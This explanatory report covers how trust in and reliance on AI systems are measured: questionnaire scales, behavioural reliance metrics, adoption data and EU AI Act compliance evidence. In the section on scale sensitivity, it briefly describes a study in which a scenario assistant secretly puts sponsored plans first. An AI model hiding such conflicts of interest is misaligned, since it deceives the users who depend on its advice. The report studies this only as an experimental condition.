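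The Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Some operators disliked older scales because words like "deceptive" attribute intentions to simple machines, so TOAST avoids such words. Four of its nine items cover understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five cover performance ("The system performs consistently"). In their 2020 validation paper, Wojton, Porter and colleagues found these two factors in both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample, and the scores predicted answers on related measures. A total of all nine items can be misleading, because a user who understands that a system performs badly would score high on understanding and low on performance.

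### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between participants' ratings of words for trust and for distrust. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Researchers who accept this conclusion reverse the ratings on the questionnaire's distrust items, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 items into one score.

Later studies mostly found two factors. Spain and colleagues found them in 2008 with 60 students, and Wright and colleagues found them in the Army data. In the largest test, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly. A two-factor model fitted much better, though still not well by every usual standard, and trust and distrust correlated at −0.70.

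These results may be compatible with the original one. Jian's participants rated the meanings of words, while Scharowski's rated a machine they had just watched. "Trust" and "distrust" can be opposite in meaning even if one person feels both. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but checks every scientific reference it supplies.

Combining trust and distrust ratings into a single score can give the same result to people with very different attitudes. Suppose a newcomer has no opinion of the chatbot and answers 1, "not at all", to all 12 items. With the distrust ratings reversed, the newcomer's average score is 3.5. The poetry lover would also score 3.5 by answering 5 to every trust item, 7 to three distrust items and 6 to the other two. The newcomer needs an introduction to the chatbot, but the poetry lover may already be using it sensibly.

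The main argument against two factors is that they may come from the wording. All the distrust items are unfavourable and all the trust items are favourable, so people who skim or misread the unfavourable ones could create a second factor by accident. Scharowski and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that the two scores relate differently to emotions. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations should be about the same size. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the research, also describes studies of online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted.

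McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), also found two factors, but kept the single score because answers to the 12 items were so consistent with one another. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using a single score. Adding items like "The system is not reliable" and "I am not wary of the system" could help separate real distrust from an effect of wording. Until somebody settles this, reporting a score for each factor is safer, since readers can still calculate the single score.

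Scoring trust and distrust separately can also show which of them changed. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with a target-recognition system under four conditions. The single combined score fell when participants had to fill in missing parts of the system's reasoning themselves. The separate trust score fell from 5.16 to 4.50, while the distrust score did not change significantly. This suggests that participants lost some confidence in the system without becoming more suspicious of it, but with only 20 people, the fall in trust was statistically marginal.

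### The US Army's survey of soldiers

In 2023 the US Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* how an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the job of measuring soldiers' trust in armed AI systems. They considered the existing trust scales too general for battle, and noted that researchers had validated them mainly on civilians and on young service members with little experience of soldiers' operations.

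The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled drones, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought alongside a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
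| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried out companies' systems in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or practised with an armed four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

Each event was meant to make the next more realistic. The virtual environment reproduced the terrain of the table-top exercise and the mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in earlier events. At the live-fire event, the researchers divided the drone users into three groups, and the drone performed more successfully for some groups than for others. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it were able to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

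To write the survey, the laboratory consulted experts at the West Point military academy, including a major and a sergeant first class. Soldiers had to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for tasks in which a mistake could kill. These included staying concealed, providing covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. Soldiers answered with five-point ratings, true-or-false choices and short explanations.

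The researchers then ran a factor analysis on answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event, which produced four factors. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was puzzling because favourable questions about trust had negative loadings, so agreeing with them lowered the factor score. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey might not clearly measure trust. They partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

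The negative loadings alone may mean little, since the direction of a factor is arbitrary. The small number of soldiers is probably a bigger problem. The HRI Scale Database's criterion for the first version of a scale is at least ten people per item, and the three events had 67 soldiers in total, enough for only six items. It is also possible that soldiers' views of an armed robot do have several parts. The factors for working properly and for danger look rather like trust and distrust.

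Because of the factor analysis, the laboratory plans to revise the survey. Without that analysis, it could have published an average trust score for each weapon, and few readers would have known how little the score meant. In 2025, the laboratory was also still analysing many hours of audio and video of soldiers planning missions and operating the machines.

### Do scores change when the system does?

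A useful scale should give different results for good and bad systems. McGrath and colleagues tested this by asking Americans to read short stories about AI. In one story, an assistant recommended either a phone plan that suited the reader or one with poor reception and too little data. The assistant's mean score on the Jian scale was 5.03 after the good advice and 3.38 after the bad. In a second study, an assistant that put sponsored plans first without telling the reader scored 2.83, compared with 5.09 for an honest one. The scale also separated good from bad versions of a self-driving car, a medical app and a flight-booking app.

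McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three items, which cover whether people feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. None mentions honesty, but the score still fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the assistant hid its sponsorship. A hospital could therefore use the short version to find out that nurses had lost trust in a tool, but not whether they thought it incompetent or dishonest. Answers to the three items are almost perfectly consistent, but that is to be expected because the items are nearly the same.

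Even one question may be enough to detect a change in trust. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared a single question with two validated questionnaires in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found them equally sensitive.

But a questionnaire can only detect differences that the people answering it have noticed, and these experiments used obvious ones. The bad chatbot in Scharowski and colleagues' videos said that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the bad car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. Evaluators often need to distinguish a system that fails once in 100 uses from one that fails once in 1,000. After 50 uses, a person has about a 60 per cent chance of having seen no failures from the worse system and a 95 per cent chance of having seen none from the better one.

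Scores can also change when the system stays the same. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) had 294 online workers sort pictures of bullets and empty casings with an automated assistant called Helper, which was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. The workers completed TOAST before starting and after each of two rounds. In the first round, they could accept or reject Helper's decisions one by one. Trust in the 60 per cent version fell, while trust in the 90 per cent version held steady. In the second, they had to hand over four decisions at a time or none. Trust in both versions fell by similar amounts, although neither had become less accurate. The workers had less control in the second round and lost up to 100 points per mistake instead of one, so either change could explain the fall. Their final TOAST scores also did not correlate with how their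 use of Helper varied with the penalty.

Another weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that people may be judging somewhat different things when they answer the same questions a second time. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found two factors in people's trust before they had used a product and three afterwards.

### Why a mean score makes a poor pass mark

Questionnaires are good for tracking changes in trust and finding the reasons for them. Razin and Alexander recommend short ones during a task and longer ones before and after it, with few enough questions that people don't tire of answering. If nurses stop trusting their hospital's medicine robot, low TOAST scores for understanding would suggest that the nurses need better training, while low scores for performance would suggest that the robot needs repairs.

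A system that makes no errors can still fail an acceptance criterion based on its mean trust score. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues write in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that human-factors researchers routinely use trust as an "assessment goalpost". In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the car that drove without a fault had a mean trust score of 4.10 and the chatbot that answered every question correctly had 4.57, so neither would pass if the hospital required a mean of 5 out of 7.

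Worse, a bad system could pass. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had time to notice the errors and stop the attacks, but had been trained to trust the system. A survey of those crews a week earlier would probably have found very high trust scores.

A pass mark would also give companies a reason to raise trust through advertising or flattering demonstrations instead of fixing faults. Users may not answer frankly. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability, the wish to give an acceptable answer, among the limits of self-report. A soldier whose commander championed a new drone may hesitate to give it a low rating. A mean rating of 4 could come from a unit in which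 everyone trusts the drone moderately, or from one in which half the soldiers trust it completely and half not at all.

A better criterion would be how much more users trust a system where it works well than where it works badly. By that standard, the 2.00 that viewers gave the inaccurate chatbot was as good a result as the 4.57 they gave the accurate one. The hospital could ask its nurses separately about the robot in empty corridors and in crowded ones, but it could interpret their answers only if its evaluators had measured how often the robot fails in each.

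## What does users' behaviour show about their trust?

A nurse who gives the hospital's medicine robot 6 out of 7 for trust on a questionnaire may still carry urgent doses to the ward by hand. Unlike trust, reliance is something people do, so researchers can observe it directly. They must then judge whether the reliance was wise and how much of it came from trust.

Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, not simply more trust. They describe two opposite failures: misuse, which is relying on automation when it isn't reliable, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that works. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the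 benefit. Raising trust might have helped the paper mills, but it would have made the ship's crew even less likely to check their position.

In Lee and See's model, trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. People's beliefs about the system shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to use it, but whether they carry out that intention depends on circumstances. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

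### Measuring reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is adoption, the share of people who use a system at all. The next simplest is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of a user's decisions that match the system's. It can be high just because the user and the system tend to reach the same answers. The paper's switch fraction avoids this problem by measuring how often users whose first answer differed from the AI's changed to the AI's answer. Measuring it requires people to answer both before and after they see the advice.

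None of these measures takes account of whether the AI was right. Researchers therefore also count over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, saw a flaw in the usual way of counting these. If a doctor and an AI both miss a fracture, the doctor has accepted wrong advice, but would have made the same mistake alone. They proposed two ratios that leave out cases of initial agreement:

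Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched to the AI's correct answer / all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept a correct answer / all cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will score 1 on both in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

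Suppose a junior doctor decides whether each of 200 X-rays shows a fracture, then sees an AI's answer and decides again. The doctor's first answer matches the AI's on 140 X-rays, of which both get 120 right and 20 wrong, and the doctor keeps all 140 answers. They disagree on the other 60. The AI is right on 40 of these, and the doctor switches to its answer on 30, so RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75. The doctor is right on the remaining 20 but keeps the original answer on only 8, so RSR is 8/20, or 0.40.

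| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 182 final answers match the AI's, out of 200 | 91% |
| Switch fraction | 42 switches out of 60 disagreements | 70% |
| Accuracy before advice | 140 right out of 200 | 70% |
| Accuracy after advice | 158 right out of 200 | 79% |
| RAIR | 30 out of 40 | 0.75 |
| RSR | 8 out of 20 | 0.40 |

After seeing the AI's advice, the doctor corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 12 correct ones, so accuracy rose by nine percentage points. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor was initially right, the doctor gave up the right answer in 12 of 20 cases. This is a serious problem if the hospital is counting on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss it and call the trial a success.

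Evaluators need to look at RAIR and RSR together. A doctor who always obeyed the AI would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. If someone decided whether to switch by tossing a coin, even a biased one, the two ratios would add up to about 1. The junior doctor followed the AI in 75 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 60 per cent of those where it was wrong. The doctor's ratios therefore add up to 1.15, which means the doctor can tell good advice from bad, but only slightly.

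The same sum casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' own conclusions, in which they took a high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Participants who saw no explanations had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. This means they switched in 30 per cent of cases when the AI was right and in 28 per cent when it was wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the AI advised. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, had a RAIR of 0.39 and an RSR of 0.69. This suggests a little more discernment, although the difference in RAIR was only borderline significant.

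Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. The junior doctor's reliance fails this test, because the doctor was right on 158 X-rays with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have been right on 160.

### Why reliance is hard to test

Few decisions in a trial show whether users can catch errors. Only 20 of the junior doctor's 200 decisions count towards RSR. The doctor succeeded in 8 of them, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.64 for the true RSR. The doctor might therefore catch anywhere from one error in five to nearly two in three.

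The problem gets worse as AI becomes more accurate. If the AI misread only 1 X-ray in 100, a trial with 200 X-rays would include about two errors, and the doctor might make the same mistake on one of them. Researchers get round this by choosing cases the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 per cent accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. However, a person who sees the AI fail half the time may be warier than a nurse who has just seen 500 correct outputs in a row.

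To measure RAIR and RSR, researchers ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for reducing over-reliance, called "cognitive forcing", that also makes users give their own prediction first. People in these experiments may therefore be more careful than they would be at work, where the AI's answer often appears straight away.

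### What 22 experiments found

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results and found three views of what appropriate reliance is.

Ten studies took the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the user had already made the same mistake. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two took a "dominance" view, which concerns how far technology sways people, for better or worse. It classifies all eight combinations of whether the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer were right or wrong. If a doctor and an AI both miss a fracture and the doctor then looks again and finds it, the dominance view counts this as a benefit, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out.

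The choice of formula can greatly change the over-reliance rate. Under the traditional formula, the junior doctor accepted 32 of the AI's 40 wrong answers, a rate of 80 per cent. Leaving out the 20 X-rays that the doctor and the AI both got wrong at first gives 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 12 by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. A hospital comparing two products could therefore pick the worse one if the suppliers used different formulas.

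Researchers have tried many ways to improve reliance, with mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions helped. Explanations that used examples or highlighted features mostly made no difference, and the same was true of showing how uncertain the AI was. The negative influences included difficult tasks and a bad first impression of the AI, which are conditions users face rather than attempts to improve reliance.

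A rise in appropriate reliance may not mean that people have become better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. If an AI is usually right, people can raise their overall score just by following it more often, so developers should report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

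The review also shows how little researchers know about frontline users. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Seven studies simulated the AI. The tasks included identifying birds, completing mazes and judging film reviews. A frontline user such as a radiologist has years of training, a reputation to protect and patients who may die. It isn't obvious in which direction these differences would change the results. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which experts rightly rejected some flawed advice but also dismissed good suggestions, partly to protect their professional identity.

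Almost all the measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that the user either takes it or doesn't. This works for diagnosing a fracture, but much less well for a chatbot's summary of a patient's notes, which may contain nine correct statements and one invented allergy. A nurse might keep half the summary and rewrite the rest, which RAIR can't score. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for generative AI.

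### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases?

The junior doctor's results seem to contradict each other. The doctor did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the doctor should have followed it more often. But the doctor accepted 12 wrong answers and rejected only 10 correct ones, which suggests following it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments, and think it arises because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up knowing how often to follow an AI with knowing when to follow it.

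They separate the two with statistical decision theory, which compares real people's choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The junior doctor chose the AI's answer in 42 of 60 disagreements, a reliance level of 70 per cent. Their method then compares four scores, which for the doctor are numbers of correct answers in the 60 disagreements:

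- The baseline, *R*₀, is the better score from always following the AI or always following the person. Always following the AI would give 40.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks the better answer in each case. If the X-rays contain enough information to do this perfectly, the score is 60.
- The constrained benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person did. This decision-maker follows the AI in the 40 cases where it is right and in 2 where it is wrong, and scores 58.
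- The person's actual score, *B*, is 38.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ = *R* − *R*₀, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the two sets of answers. Here it is 20. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ = (60 − 58) / 20 = 0.1

Discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ = (58 − 38) / 20 = 1.0

The doctor missed 22 correct answers, 2 from following the AI too often and 20 from following it in the wrong cases. Teaching the doctor to be generally more sceptical would therefore recover very few of them. The doctor needs to know which kinds of X-ray the AI misreads.

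The method can also weight mistakes by how serious they are. The hospital could penalise a missed fracture more than an unnecessary plaster cast, whereas RAIR and RSR count all errors equally.

Guo and colleagues used it to reanalyse three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with advice from an AI of similar ability. They did better than people or the AI working alone, but explanations didn't help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little, while following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more.

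In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. The participants' failure to beat the AI therefore showed little about how sensibly they had used it. Telling them how accurate the AI was reduced their discrimination loss more than showing them a heatmap of the words it had relied on.

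The results depend heavily on the benchmark. A score of 60 assumes that an ideal doctor could always tell from the X-ray whose answer was right. If nothing on the screen gave any clue, the best policy would be to follow the AI in all 60 disagreements and get 40 right. By that standard, the junior doctor, who followed it in 42, would be relying on it too little. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two benchmarks. One treats every outcome as predictable, which is too generous, and the other groups similar cases together, which is too strict. Their conclusions about the three experiments held with both. A hospital with a few hundred X-rays may get two benchmarks that are far apart.

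### When trust and reliance come apart

Experiments suggest that the trust people report on questionnaires is a weak guide to how much they rely on an AI. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's correct advice than people who didn't, but the two groups rated their trust in the AI about equally, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

Warren and colleagues asked 208 crowd workers to check claims with an AI's help. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to read the evidence behind those explanations. Two people could therefore accept the same verdict, one because the explanation sounded right and the other after reading the evidence.

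Use of a system can also change while trust stays the same. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with different versions of a chatbot about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis and a warm tone, and varied its response speed. People sent it more messages than they sent the most machine-like version. Participants then played a game with real incentives in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The average was almost exactly the same for both versions. A company that measured trust by the length of conversations would have wrongly concluded that the humanlike design increased it. The result might be different for medical or financial advice, where people have more to lose.

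Pal and colleagues found that students often relied on AI even though they trusted it less than teaching assistants. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students avoided asking teaching assistants for help because they feared being a nuisance or looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should," despite knowing that AI made mistakes.

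This was a very small study, and the students described their reliance in interviews, so nobody observed how they used AI in their own work. It offers a plausible reason why people's reliance on AI may not match their trust in it. The students may have based their trust on who was likely to be right and their reliance on who was easy to ask. If so, making the AI more accurate might raise their trust without much changing how often they used it.

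Software developers show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that developers in the company's annual survey used AI more but trusted it less. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. Daily users made up 47.1 per cent and weekly users another 17.7 per cent. But The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that only 33 per cent trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43 per cent. The share who distrusted AI's accuracy rose from 31 to 46 per cent, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

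These figures imply that many developers regularly use tools they don't say they trust. About 65 per cent of respondents used AI at least weekly. Even if everyone who trusted its accuracy was among them, about 32 per cent of respondents used it at least weekly without saying they trusted it, assuming that much the same people answered both questions. The survey, which ran from May to June 2025, had more than 49,000 responses, but Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the respondents chose to take part and may differ from developers in general.

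Using AI without trusting its accuracy may be sensible. A developer can run AI-written code, test it and discard it if it fails, so the tool only has to be right often enough to justify the time spent checking, though developers can misjudge whether it saves them time overall. A pilot or soldier often cannot test a recommendation before acting on it, and would need much more trust to use the same tool.

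### Does adoption show trust?

Plummer wants soldiers, rather than engineers or lawyers, to define trustworthy AI, and would judge a system partly by whether they find it reliable and easy enough to adopt. Adoption is a useful measure because it is easy to record, reflects what people do when they have work to finish, and can expose a system that passes every laboratory test but that nobody wants. If soldiers keep leaving a drone in its box, something is wrong, though the problem may simply be that it takes 20 minutes to unpack.

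High adoption is harder to interpret. Soldiers use the equipment they are ordered to use, and office workers may have to use whatever software their employer has bought. Their usage figures may show only that they follow instructions. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research on legal and organisational settings in which reliance varied more with pressure to answer to other people than with measured trust. They add that people may rely on AI because they are short of time or because it lets them shift the blame for errors.

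Other people use AI because they have no alternative. Pal and colleagues quote a student who called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A soldier whose radio link has failed and whose only map is on an AI planning tool is in a similar position. Both would count as adopters, and they would use the AI more as their alternatives got worse.

Low use can also be mistaken for distrust. A radiologist may trust a tool but not use it until the hospital has approved it, and the operators Lee and See describe may trust a controller that they have no time to switch on. Low adoption can come from paperwork or a clumsy interface as well as from distrust.

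Adoption figures also combine uses that call for different amounts of trust. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person distinguishes between a system's functions and modes when trusting it. One developer might let AI write test data but not the code that handles passwords, while a colleague lets it write both. An adoption survey would count each of them as a daily user.

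Adoption is better evidence of trust when people have a real choice. The Army could train soldiers equally well on a new drone and on their existing way of scouting, then let them choose between the two before each mission without influence from their commander. Testers who already knew that the drone performed well in calm weather and badly in high wind could compare the soldiers' choices in each. A unit that used the drone on 60 per cent of missions, nearly all in calm weather, would have a lower adoption rate than one that used it on every mission, but its trust would be much better calibrated.

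## What do legal and compliance reviewers count as proof?

Legal and compliance reviewers ask whether an organisation can show that it met its duties and name the person or company responsible for the result. They might refuse to approve a drone that passed every test and won the trust of every soldier who flew it, because nobody had recorded who was responsible for its mistakes. Reviewers seldom run a system themselves, so most of their evidence is written, including the evaluators' test reports.

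### Seven duties and the records they produce

The European Union's AI Act sets out these duties in unusual detail. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the text as amended in July 2026. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a deployer.

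Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals software that looks for fractures on X-rays. Articles 9 to 15 would require it to produce roughly the following evidence:

| Article | Duty | What a reviewer would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | A risk file listing foreseeable harms and misuse, the measures against each, and the reasons for accepting the risk that remains |
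| 10 | Use suitable data | Records of where the X-rays came from, who labelled them, which patients are missing and what checks for bias found |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale | An up-to-date file showing how the software meets each requirement |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Logs that let someone trace what the software did |
| 13 | Inform the deployer | Instructions giving the software's purpose, its accuracy and the conditions that make it less accurate |
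| 14 | Allow human oversight | Proof that a doctor can understand, override and stop the software |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Accuracy figures, and the results of tests for faults and cyberattacks |

Some of this is ordinary test engineering. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The provider must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer can easily confirm that the manual contains a warning about this bias, but cannot easily confirm that the people overseeing the system will heed it.

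A hospital might overlook that the risk file covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If the software becomes dangerous because the hospital has too few radiologists to check its output, the provider may have no duty to deal with that risk.

### From the file to the CE mark

Conformity assessment is the procedure for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets these requirements. It works roughly as follows:

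1. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses can escape the label if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document that judgement and register the system.
2. The provider sets up a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, and it must state what managers and other staff are responsible for.
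3. The provider tests the system and compiles the technical file.
4. Somebody checks the system, the file and the procedures against the Act. For most of the sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this itself. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need a "notified body", an outside assessor designated by a national authority. For medical devices and other regulated products, the check becomes part of the existing product approval, which often involves a notified body already.
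5. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, where the Act requires it, enters the system in an EU database.
6. After the sale, the provider monitors the system and reports serious incidents. It keeps the file for ten years and the logs for at least six months. If it changes the system substantially in a way the original assessment did not foresee, it must repeat the assessment.

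A CE mark on a hiring tool will usually mean that its maker has checked its own work and accepted legal responsibility for the conclusion, while on fracture software it will often mean that an outside assessor has checked the product too.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them only days before the first were due to take effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's summary, sets the old dates beside the new ones:

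| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly, and a single sale before that date is enough to qualify for the exemption. If the company sells one copy of its fracture software in July 2028, it can go on selling the same version in 2031 without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

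The medicine robot from earlier sections would probably count as machinery, which the amendments moved out of the main high-risk regime. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the separate machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify by whom, and Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative". This vagueness is reasonable because the same articles cover AI used in exam proctoring, gas supply and fracture detection, and no single number could suit them all. But a reviewer cannot decide whether a system complies without a threshold, so someone has to set one.

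The provider initially decides how accurate its product must be. Suppose two companies make software that finds 90 per cent of bone fractures in tests. One company set its minimum at 85 per cent and the other at 95, so the first product passes and the second fails, although they are equally good. A reviewer can check that each company set its threshold before testing, gave reasons for it and declared the result in the instructions. But the reviewer needs some outside reference to reject 85 per cent as too low.

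Harmonised standards should provide many of these references. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) reported that the first such standard for the AI Act was still out for public comment. The European Union gives late standards as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards remain unfinished, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead.

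A standard may set out how to choose and justify a threshold without giving the number. The provider would then choose the number, and a notified body, a national market surveillance authority and eventually a court could challenge that choice.

### A certificate, a framework and a weapons review

Companies often show reviewers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses its risks, acts on them and corrects what goes wrong. The certificate does not cover any particular product, so a company could hold one and still sell software that misses half of all fractures on X-rays, if its procedures had failed to catch the problem.

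Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call certification the strongest sign of due diligence now available, but say it does not provide the technical evidence that Articles 9 to 15 require. A hospital could therefore take the certificate as a reason to expect a well-kept file, but still ask to see the file.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations use it to look for gaps in their own work. It has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificate for following it.

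All three schemes call for much of the same information under different names. A bank that checks its lending data for bias would file the result under Article 10 for the AI Act, control A.7.4 for the ISO standard and Measure 2.6 for the NIST framework, according to a comparison by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues.

The AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use. The US Defense Department reviews autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, under its Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition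 and sustainment for the fielding decision.

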